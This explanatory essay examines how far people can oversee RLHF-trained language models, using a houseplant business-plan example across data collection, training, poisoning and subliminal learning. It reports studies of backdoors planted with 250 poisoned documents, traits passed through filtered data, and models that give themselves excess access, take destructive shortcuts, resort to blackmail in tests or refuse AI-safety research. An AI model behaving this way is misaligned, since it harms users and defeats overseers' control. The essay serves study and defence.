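# The limits of end-to-end human oversight of large language models trained with RLHF

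## What oversight of a language model would have to cover

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Billions of numbers, called weights, determine what it writes. Developers set the weights by running training programs rather than choosing each one themselves. These programs adjust the weights in stages, first using an enormous quantity of collected text and later using judgments of the model's own answers.

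Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of bringing people into the training of a language model. People compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Oversight is broader than this. It means that people examine a system, or the process that makes it, and have the power to act on what they find. End-to-end oversight would cover every stage that shapes the model's behaviour, from collecting the first web page to running the finished product. RLHF involves people at a few of these stages, so whether it amounts to oversight of the whole depends a good deal on what happens at the others.

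### The production chain

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the basic steps, in order, as data acquisition, pretraining, finetuning, preference tuning and inference (running the model). Real projects add steps, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes the pipelines as increasingly elaborate. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* lists six rounds of training for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, with three before the base model is ready and three after.

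Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a houseplant subscription, says she is about to leave her job for it, and asks for feedback. The plan charges £20 a box, but four pages later it lists costs of £26 a box. A good answer would kindly point out that she would lose £6 on each box before commenting on minor details such as the logo.

The chain starts with data collection, which turns web pages, books, articles and code into a cleaned training corpus. People choose the sources and write the filtering rules, or pick another model to do the filtering. The corpus probably contains threads in which strangers criticize each other's business ideas in detail, and also many pages that promote start-ups enthusiastically. The balance between them has some effect on the houseplant answer, but very probably no one set that balance with business plans in mind.

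Pretraining trains a network, whose weights start out random, to predict the next token in that corpus. The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. A base model given the houseplant plan might well write the plan's next section.

Everything after pretraining is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer requests, using example prompts and answers, some written by people and many by other models. If the examples of feedback on drafts tend to open with praise, the houseplant answer will tend to do the same.

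Then the raters come in: people whom the developer pays to compare or score outputs. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the two answers with that label make a preference pair. One answer to a business plan might catch a £6 loss on every box while the other is warm and nicely organised. A rater who doesn't check the sums could easily choose the warm one. (Human raters are not the only source. *From Tokens To Agents* also mentions upvoted Reddit comments and AI evaluators.)

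Developers use thousands of preference pairs to train the reward model, a separate network that learns to give any answer a single score. It then scores answers in place of the raters. None of them has seen the houseplant plan, but the reward model will still score an answer to it, using whatever patterns it found in their other choices. Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs.

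Reinforcement learning uses prompts and scores to update the model's weights. Engineers call the model the policy during this training. In each episode, the policy attempts a task and a grader assigns a reward. The training program then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model, which is a fixed earlier copy. The grader may be the reward model, another language model with written instructions, or an ordinary program. If warm answers score slightly higher than accurate ones over many thousands of episodes, the houseplant answer becomes warmer without anyone having decided that it should.

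The developer then tests the trained model and uses the results to decide whether to release it, retrain it or hold it back. The developer may well test for flattery, but whether any test includes a business plan whose fault lies in two numbers four pages apart depends on who wrote the tests.

In deployment, the model is part of a product that also includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) and perhaps some filters. One line in the system prompt about being encouraging can change what the houseplant user reads without changing the weights. Her thumbs-up may later become new preference data for the developer.

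A language model's production chain is connected to the chains of the many other models used to build it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a program that reads the public documents behind a model, lists the models and datasets that went into it, and then does the same for each item on the list. For four unusually well-documented releases, it recovered 1,060 verified dependencies, in chains up to eight links long. It traced Olmo 3 to 90 models from outside Ai2 and 13 of Ai2's own. In one branch of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the judge for prompts with no checkable answer was Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A request for feedback on a business plan has no checkable answer, so the score for a response could come from another company's model, which has its own production chain.

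### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "oversight" from "control" by timing and level, though writers on AI policy often use the terms interchangeably. Control acts on the system itself, before or during operation, to prevent failures. Examples include a programmed limit, a sandbox, and a person who must approve each action. Oversight belongs to management or governance, or happens after the fact. It finds failures, gets them repaired, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. Under this distinction, red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before launch, counts as oversight because it finds faults but doesn't fix them. Preventing harm still requires a control, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or stopping the release.

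On these definitions RLHF is a control. Manheim and Homewood class it that way because earlier training may keep a model from producing bad output that it is still capable of producing. RLHF is usually presented instead as a straightforward way of ensuring AI oversight, a claim that Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) report and reject in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*

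Rating is partly oversight, because a rater examines the model's output. But her judgments are used to train the reward model, which is a control. She can't check what the reward model learned from her choice, and she can't hold up a release. A lorry's speed limiter is also a control, and oversight is the job of the inspector who checks that the limiter works and can take the lorry off the road.

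The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality checker at the end, which can be described as a machine plus a separate overseer or as a single system with a person inside it. They think either description is fine as long as management states which it means and what the person is there to accomplish. They worry about designs that are called "human in the loop" but include a human only to satisfy a formal requirement and give that person's judgment no effect.

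### Three questions for every stage

Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a crude measure of supervision in general. They give it only one sentence, as something to use when no better measure exists. Multiplying the terms is useful because it shows that shortfalls compound and that a zero in any term makes the whole product zero. If people examine half of what a system does, notice half the faults in that half, and repair half of those, they have repaired one fault in eight.

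For the production chain, the same idea turns into three questions:

1. Could a person see what happens at this stage?
2. Did anyone look?
3. Could what they saw change the result?

Seeing a language model's workings has to include understanding them. An engineer can print out a model's weights and learn almost nothing from them. Manheim and Homewood ask that an overseer understand a system's inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how it responds to change. They treat the ability to detect failures as the one requirement for every form of oversight.

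The answers also depend on who is asking. An outsider can see very little of how a closed commercial model was made, but far more of how Olmo 3 was. Ai2 (2025) calls it an entirely transparent pipeline from data to deployment, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of the developers, says the public can download the training data, the code, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the training logs and a technical report. That is about as good an answer to the first question as anyone gives. It leaves the other two open, because published data may never be read, and an outsider who finds a problem has no say over the next training run.

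In the houseplant case, a rater reading a similar plan could see the loss. She may not look for it, especially if she is short of time, and even if she does, her choice is one preference pair among thousands.

### The case against RLHF as it stood in 2023

Most later criticism of RLHF starts from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey by 32 researchers. It groups RLHF's problems by the step they belong to: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model or optimising the policy. A short fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together.

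The survey also labels each problem as tractable or fundamental. Better methods could address a tractable problem without abandoning RLHF. Better practice can ease a fundamental problem, but only a method that is no longer a form of RLHF could overcome it, so developers have to either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safeguards. Going by the survey's headings, 13 of the 23 problems are tractable and 10 are fundamental.

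| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Raters make careless mistakes (tractable); people cannot judge difficult tasks well (fundamental) |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Evaluating a reward model is expensive (tractable); optimising against an imperfect one leads to reward hacking, a high reward without the behaviour the designers wanted (fundamental) |
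| Policy | 4 | 2 | Attackers can find inputs that break it (tractable); it can fail in deployment even if every training reward was correct (fundamental) |
| Joint training of both | 2 | 0 | Errors in the reward model can build up as the policy changes (tractable) |

The reward model stands out because four of its five problems are fundamental. It is also the only component in the list whose sole purpose is to apply human judgment to outputs that no human reviews.

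Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, so the labels are only a rough guide. A problem they call tractable can be far from solved. They put attacks on the policy in that group, for example, but concede that certified robustness against realistic attacks has so far proved out of reach. Some fundamental problems also extend beyond RLHF. A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, which they say is a limit of AI alignment as a whole that any other training method would run into.

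The survey also belongs to its date. Its examples are GPT-4, the first Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, and its standard case is a human comparing two chatbot answers. Adhikesaven and colleagues describe a later practice in which models write training examples, filter data, supply preferences and act as judges, so "human feedback" now names only part of what goes into the reward. The taxonomy covers the middle of the chain, too. Pretraining appears in its formal framework as an optional step zero. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who restate the taxonomy a year later, point out that it concerns the technical side of training and leaves out how users interact with the result. (The survey's recommendations reach further. They ask developers to disclose their pretraining data and to plan for monitoring after release.)

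### Is the standard too high?

An engineer might well object to the three questions. Engineers specify what a part must do, sample the output, test the assembled product and investigate failures, without inspecting every weld in a ship or watching every switch in a processor, and people trust their lives to the result. Manheim and Homewood give the examples of a fuel-injection controller, which runs too fast for any person to supervise and so has limits set in advance by its designers, and automatic flight guidance, which comes with a stated range of altitudes, speeds and weather. RLHF itself began as a way to limit how much people had to review. As Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues recount, the 2017 experiments that popularised it trained agents in games and simulated robotics with human feedback on less than one per cent of the agents' interactions. On this view, a developer that samples,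 tests and retrains is doing what other industries do.

If end-to-end oversight required someone to read every document and score every answer, it would be impossible, and probably not worth having. Sampling and testing are also forms of oversight. But indirect oversight works in a factory because the factory meets certain conditions, and whether language models meet them is a factual question that the analogy can't settle.

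Specifying what a language model should do is already difficult. A bolt has a drawing with tolerances on it, but it is hard to say what the tolerance would be on a reply to a bad business plan. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues invoke what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility, which is that software can do so many things that people can no longer state what it should do, or even what it should not. A model that has to handle any request is an extreme case. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also quote a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit.

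Without a full specification, oversight depends more on sampling, and the samples have to represent the whole. Casper and colleagues argue that no finite sample can perfectly represent an endless range of possible inputs, and that what users send after release will always differ from what the developer trained and tested on. Perfection is a high standard, though, and factory samples don't meet it either. Their more worrying point is that, in the usual arrangement, the reward model tends to be inaccurate on answers unlike those it learned from. Unlike a lathe, which does not drift towards errors its gauge fails to measure, the policy moves towards those answers as it trains.

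Overseers must also recognise a fault when they see one. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They add that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they approve of the output. Human approval also trained the reward model, so this evaluation is not an independent check. A faulty but pleasing answer that the raters approved has a fair chance of winning the evaluators' approval too.

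Finally, someone has to be able to trace a fault and repair it. A sheared bolt can be traced by its batch number to a machine and a shift, but when a model praises a plan that loses £6 a box, the cause could lie in the corpus, the fine-tuning examples, the raters, the reward model, a borrowed judge or the system prompt. Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to trace dependencies by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still did not have a reasonably complete picture. ModSleuth later found some links that the model's own developers had not known about, and because it reads only public documents, its results are a lower bound. There were too many links for people to verify, so the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, help check the evidence.

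Tracing can work where the records exist. Olmo 3's developers knew what was in a dataset that several models had helped to write, so they could keep only the reasoning samples that Meta's Llama models had no part in producing. But fixing a behavior requires knowing its cause, and such records show only which models contributed to training. They can show that Qwen3-32B scored some of Olmo 3's answers during training, but not that those scores are the reason a model tells someone to quit her job and sell houseplants.

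## Training data: what nobody reads, and what reading would not reveal

The training corpus is far too large for anyone to read. A realistic size for a recent large model is 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.25 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of an English word. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read 30 million words a year, so reading the whole corpus once would take about 375,000 person-years.

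Research models are smaller, but their training data is still too large for a team to read in practice. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters (weights) on 3.32 billion tokens, which would take one person 83 years to read full-time. The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 6,500 years of reading. These estimates are low because they allow no time to think about the text. Nobody who finished would remember enough of it to notice that a million scattered documents shared the same slant.

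An engineer can read any document in the training data, but not all of them. Even with enough readers to cover everything, some effects would be missed, because some data changes a model in ways its content doesn't show.

### Filters as editors

Developers mostly shape the corpus with filtering rules and trained classifiers. The rules drop whole classes of document, such as duplicates or pages with almost no text, and the classifiers score what is left. Developers read samples to see whether the result looks right, then run the rules and classifiers over billions of documents that nobody reads.

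A classifier turns a small amount of human judgment into a very large number of decisions. People label some examples, a program fits a network to the labels, and the network gives every document a score. The developer picks a threshold and discards whatever falls below it.

Korbak and colleagues had to make many choices to build one of the filters they tried, which was meant to remove offensive text. They used Detoxify, an off-the-shelf classifier trained on online comments, and defined "toxicity" as a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might make people leave a discussion. Their corpus came from the Pile, a public text collection with documents much longer than a comment, so they split each document into sentences and averaged the sentences' scores. They then set the threshold at a percentile, which removes a fixed share of the corpus regardless of how much of it is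 offensive.

Reasonable filtering choices can still remove useful advice from the training data. For example, a stranger in a forum thread might tell someone that her subscription plan is idiotic because she will lose £6 on every box. The comment is rude but correct, and a toxicity filter will probably score it worse than a cheerful article about following your dreams. If enough threads like it are removed, the model sees less blunt financial criticism and relatively more encouragement. The engineer who set the threshold to catch abuse has unknowingly changed which business advice the model learns from. When another language model does the filtering, the labels may not come from people.

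Reading samples catches some of these mistakes but can miss many. The documents in Korbak and colleagues' corpus averaged about 1,700 tokens, and at that length 15 trillion tokens make roughly 8.8 billion documents. Suppose a filter removes a tenth of them, and an engineer reads 1,000 of the removed documents at random and finds none that should have stayed. By the usual statistical rule, when *n* samples contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the filter is probably wrong about at most 0.3 per cent of what it removes. But 0.3 per cent of 880 million is still up to 2.6 million documents. Their loss hardly matters if they are scattered at random, but if they are mostly about one subject, the corpus may have lost much of what it had on that subject, and her sample would not reveal it.

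Stricter filtering isn't obviously the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that removing undesirable text severely reduced models' capabilities and that a less diverse corpus amplified existing social biases.

### A few hundred documents

Filtering errors are accidental, but anyone who can publish a web page can try to put text into a corpus deliberately, which is known as data poisoning. A common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

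Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. That would be 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model above, so larger models looked safer. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every configuration three times, training 72 models in total. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which does little harm and is easy to measure.

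A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to install the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training tokens, which was 0.00016 per cent for the largest model.

A person reading random documents from that corpus full-time for a year would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. She would probably notice it, because the poisoned documents in this study contained long stretches of nonsense. A program could also search for nonsense, if someone thought to write one. So the experiment mainly illustrates the difficulty of reading enough of the corpus. Ordinary tests of the finished model would also be unlikely to reveal the poisoning, since the model behaves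 normally without the trigger.

Anthropic says in its summary of the work that it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or to more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. Souly and colleagues did see the same pattern in fine-tuning, though. They used a backdoor to make one of Meta's Llama models comply with harmful requests, and success again depended mostly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

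Later training may also remove some of the damage even if nobody has found it. When Souly and colleagues kept training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor faded, but slowly, and at speeds they couldn't explain from their three cases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a subtler kind of poison, text planted in public discussions to make a model favour one entity over another. With 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned, a base model of 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was 7.4 points, or about 40 per cent of the original effect. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15 per cent of the effect survived fine-tuning. That is a good sign for large models, if the trend continues well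 beyond 1.3 billion parameters.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes measures against deliberate corruption of training data but says they cannot definitively rule it out.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a preference from data in which a reader would find no trace of it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the standard procedure:

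1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining replies. The student never receives the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names owls much more than it did before.

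Coverage isn't the difficulty here, because one person could read a typical dataset in full. It has 10,000 replies of about ten numbers each, or about 100,000 numbers, which would take under seven hours to read at 250 numbers a minute.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews some partial explanations of how a student model picks up its teacher's preference. One group of researchers found that words and numbers can become entangled inside a network, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of "087". Another group traced most of the effect to rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. When they excluded these positions from training, the student mostly failed to pick up the preference.

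These entanglements depend on a network's particular weights, which would explain why the teacher and student usually need the same starting point. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. The risk is therefore probably greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to write training examples for another version built on the same base.

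A fondness for owls is harmless, and a system prompt could produce it just as well. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether traits that matter more can be passed on through data filtered to remove anything related to them.

| What the teacher had | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A backdoor: answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of replies to female names | 0.0% for male names |
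| Skill at counting letters | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| A tendency to cheat in a chess game it cannot win fairly | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The backdoor is the most worrying of these results, because the student learned both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it from data that contained neither names nor French. When prompts contained female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training, the student also answered in French 20.2 per cent of the time.

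In the table's backdoor and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position, not just from the token the teacher wrote. These probabilities carry much more information than the text. A developer needs access to them to train on them, and a person reading the text wouldn't see them. The student did learn letter counting from ordinary text. In a fourth experiment, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on plain text picked up the answer format, but its predictions were no better than guessing the average. In every experiment, the student performed worse than its teacher.

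A student model can also pick up the topic of its teacher's bias but little of the attitude. Amjith and colleagues compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-haters named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, against 42 per cent for students of the cat-lovers and 8 per cent for the original model. So even someone who knew exactly what was wrong with the teacher might predict the wrong fault in the student.

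### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the whole effect depends on a shortcut. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α scales the change. At rank 8, training adjusts a small fraction of the parameters that full fine-tuning would.

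Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on 10,000 examples at many ranks. The preference was strongest at middling ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. A student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one, compared with 8.9 per cent for an untrained model. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile and unstable way of passing on behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that preferences passed only with low-rank training and an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

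Feng and colleagues then found that the left side of the inverted U disappeared when they tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need much larger steps. With separate tuning, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student.

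With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so the effect does not appear to be specific to LoRA. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. High-rank students showed less of the preference after 40 passes over 10,000 examples than after two passes over 25,800. Plain gradient descent, without an adaptive optimiser, also transferred the preference once there was enough varied data.

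Feng and colleagues suspect that simplicity explains all of this. A student with many trainable weights and few examples can memorise the examples. Memorising gets harder with more examples or a lower rank, until the simplest way to reproduce the teacher's numbers is to become slightly more like the teacher. To test this, they penalised large weight changes in high-rank students, and those students picked up the preference too. This result is awkward because developers often use such penalties to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much.

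Subliminal learning does not seem to need LoRA, but some of the evidence that it is fragile still holds. Feng and colleagues report results for each setting at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures show how much transfer is possible rather than how much a typical training run would produce. They also tested students under the same default system prompt used in training, so their results don't address Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts. A product whose system prompt differs from the one used in training might happen to be partly protected.

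Both groups' experiments suggest that the same numbers can have almost no effect under one training set-up and a strong effect under another. This may be the more important point for oversight, because an auditor who approves a dataset without knowing how the developer will train on it has missed part of what determines its effect.

### Choosing data can be enough

In subliminal learning a biased model writes the data. Feng and colleagues also studied a technique from another group, logit-linear selection, in which no biased model writes anything. It starts from an existing set of preference pairs, such as answers from Stack Exchange, and keeps some of them. For each pair, with prompt p, preferred answer r⁺ and rejected answer r⁻, it calculates

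w = [log π(r⁺|p,s) − log π(r⁻|p,s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

Here π is a language model's probability for an answer and s is a system prompt such as "You really love owls." The first bracket measures how much the model favours the preferred answer with the owl prompt, and the second measures this without it. A high w means the owl prompt shifts the model towards the answer that was already preferred. The researchers train a student on the highest-scoring pairs using direct preference optimisation, and in several of the datasets the student comes to favour owls.

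Every pair in the selected set is genuine and keeps its original label, so a person could check each one and find nothing to correct. A rule for keeping and discarding data can therefore shape a preference that appears in none of the kept items, which makes the earlier point about filters more serious. However, the researchers built this rule for that purpose and tested it on a one-billion-parameter model. It is unknown whether an ordinary quality filter ever does something similar by accident.

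Penalizing the student for diverging from its reference model didn't help either. On one dataset, quadrupling the penalty increased the transfer, and halving it almost removed the effect.

A filter can fail because it misses something a careful reader might have found, so its failure doesn't prove that there was nothing to see. In a related set-up called phantom transfer, the teacher favours something, such as the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary instructions. A language-model judge that has been told the target removes any answer with even a subtle sign of the preference, but the student still picks it up. Feng and colleagues report that in follow-up work, people and language models could often identify the preference, which had at first seemed invisible, by reading the remaining data.

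### Harmless items with a harmful sum

A dataset can mislead a model even without a biased teacher or an attacker. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues studied fine-tuning data from which models generalise in unexpected ways. Nief and colleagues describe one experiment in which models trained on bird names from a past century sometimes took on the persona of someone living in that century. Each old name is inoffensive and was once correct, but many together fit a writer from that period rather well, and the model seems to have learned to be that writer. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the narrow training examples, such as insecure code, are usually faulty in themselves.

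With an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by the same kind of inference from patterns in the data. No example pairs the two, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing.

Anthropic calls the general problem proxy misalignment and lists it among the faults that monitoring post-training data cannot detect. In its example, a developer trains a model to refuse some requests and help with others. Each training example may be correct, but if the requests to be refused happen to share a writing style that the others lack, the model may learn to refuse any request in that style. Anthropic found a similar problem when Claude began to refuse requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing safety datasets, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features.

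Anthropic considers faults that come from accidental generalisation less severe than those that training directly rewards, because it sees no reason for such generalisation to make a model coherent, strategic or covert. That seems a fair argument about plotting, but it is less reassuring about ordinary damage. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have had, for example, or took destructive shortcuts around obstacles. Anthropic did not know how much risk the model posed when the internal deployment began. It now thinks the behaviour came mainly from accidental generalisation of a kind it wouldn't expect to see directly in training. People found the problem by using the model, after the checks on its training data were over.

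### Marking bad text instead of deleting it

One response is to tell the model more about its data. Korbak and colleagues proposed using human preferences in pretraining, before supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. They tested several methods against ordinary pretraining and data filtering on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code in a standard style.

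The most successful method overall was conditional training. A scoring program rates every sentence (or line of code), and the training program puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The model then learns to predict the marked text in the usual way, so it still learns from the bad sentences but also learns which marker goes with them. When people use the model, they begin its output with the "good" marker.

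On 4,096 samples of the model's own writing, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training, nearly thirteen times lower. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests of capability. Starting early also helped. Models that first learned from unmarked text, and met the markers only in later fine-tuning, stayed considerably more toxic. (Filtering did beat conditional training at one thing, which was keeping to the Python style rules.)

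These were very small models, and the same classifier marked the training text and scored the output, so if Detoxify misjudged a kind of text, it would have done so in both places. The "human preferences" came from Detoxify, from a detector of personal information and from a code-style checker, not from people reading more of the corpus. Conditional training avoids some of the losses from filtering because it keeps text that a filter would delete, but it would still mark a rude and correct comment about a business plan as "bad" and a sequence of numbers from a cat-loving teacher model as "good".

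### Tracing behaviour back to data

The other response is to work backwards from the model's behaviour, using training-data attribution to try to identify which documents led to a given output. The exact test is to retrain the model without a document and see what changes, but that requires a whole training run for each document. Souly and colleagues ran a version of this test, training 72 models to establish the effect of one type of document.

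Researchers therefore use attribution methods that need less computation. Some search the corpus for passages that match an output word for word, as Ai2's OlmoTrace does for its open models. This works well for tracing a copied sentence but much less well for tracing a tone of voice. Others use the weights of one trained model to estimate how the probability of an output would have changed if a document had counted for slightly less in training. Subliminal learning is hard to trace with either method, because no passage matches the output and the effect builds up over thousands of examples. A reader shown the most influential examples would see only numbers, with no obvious reason to single them out.

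It is easier to trace a behaviour to a whole dataset. In the letter-counting work, Dubiński and colleagues trained a second student as a control, using the same 11,000 prompts but answers from a model with no special training in counting. In this version of the experiment, the student of the trained counter reached 44.1 per cent and the control stayed at 26.6 per cent, so the difference had to come from which model had written the answers. A developer that already suspects a dataset can run the same test, which requires a second fine-tuning run.

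Some methods do not require reading the documents. Amjith and colleagues translated the weight changes from fine-tuning into the words those changes made more likely. With this "weight lens", they identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model without access to the number sequences, in which a reader would find nothing. But each student had a single trait that one or two words could name, such as "cat" or "purple". A rule like answering in French after a female name would probably be harder to recognise.

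Finding the cause of a fault can lead to a real repair. Anthropic showed that the stylistic features were causing the refusals of safety research, then corrected the balance of its datasets without adding any examples about safety research. Other faults take far longer to fix. In some tests, Claude models acting as agents had resorted to blackmail, and developing a fix took several months. Anthropic believes the models learned this behaviour in pretraining and that later training failed to suppress it. The company has deliberately left certain other behaviours alone, including whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the analysis needed to fix them properly.

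## How training sets the weights without anyone choosing them

A dataset affects a model only through the training program, which turns text into small changes to the weights. Engineers completely understand the arithmetic behind those changes, which can be written in two lines, but they can't tell from it what a particular network has learned.

### One step of training

During pretraining, the program gives the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a page in the corpus reads "each box sells for £20 and costs £26, so the loss per box is £", and the next token is "6". If the network gave "6" a probability of 0.1, its loss on that token is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. A probability of 0.5 would bring the loss down to 0.7, and certainty would bring it to zero. The loss for a batch of text is the average over its T tokens:

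L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and θ stands for all the weights together.

The program then calculates the gradient, ∇L, which contains one number for each weight. That number is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. To lower the loss, the program moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

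new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

The step size, η, is small. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Nobody decided that 0.48 was a good value, and nobody could say what it is for. (Developers usually use refinements such as adaptive optimisers, but these also calculate the new weights from gradients.)

Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million takes a million steps. In a network with 100 billion weights, that makes a hundred million billion adjustments, each of which depends on the values of all the other weights at the time. People choose the loss, the data, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the step size and when to stop. The weights follow from those choices and from a random starting point.

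Supervised fine-tuning takes the same kind of step on example answers, while reinforcement learning uses rewards in place of the next-token loss. In both cases the program scores only the output. The loss on "6" is the same whether the network subtracted 20 from 26, reproduced a similar page or guessed.

### The coin at the end of the level

Two networks can earn the same training score by following different rules. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a small agent that plays a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ignored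 it and carried on to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards on every training level, so no training score could have separated them. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but applies them to a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They expect training to favour whichever rule is easier to learn, and going right is probably easier than recognising a coin. Even "go right" was only a hypothesis, because the agent might have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour one explanation.

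A test score can also hide the problem by looking like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, while an agent that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5 per cent.

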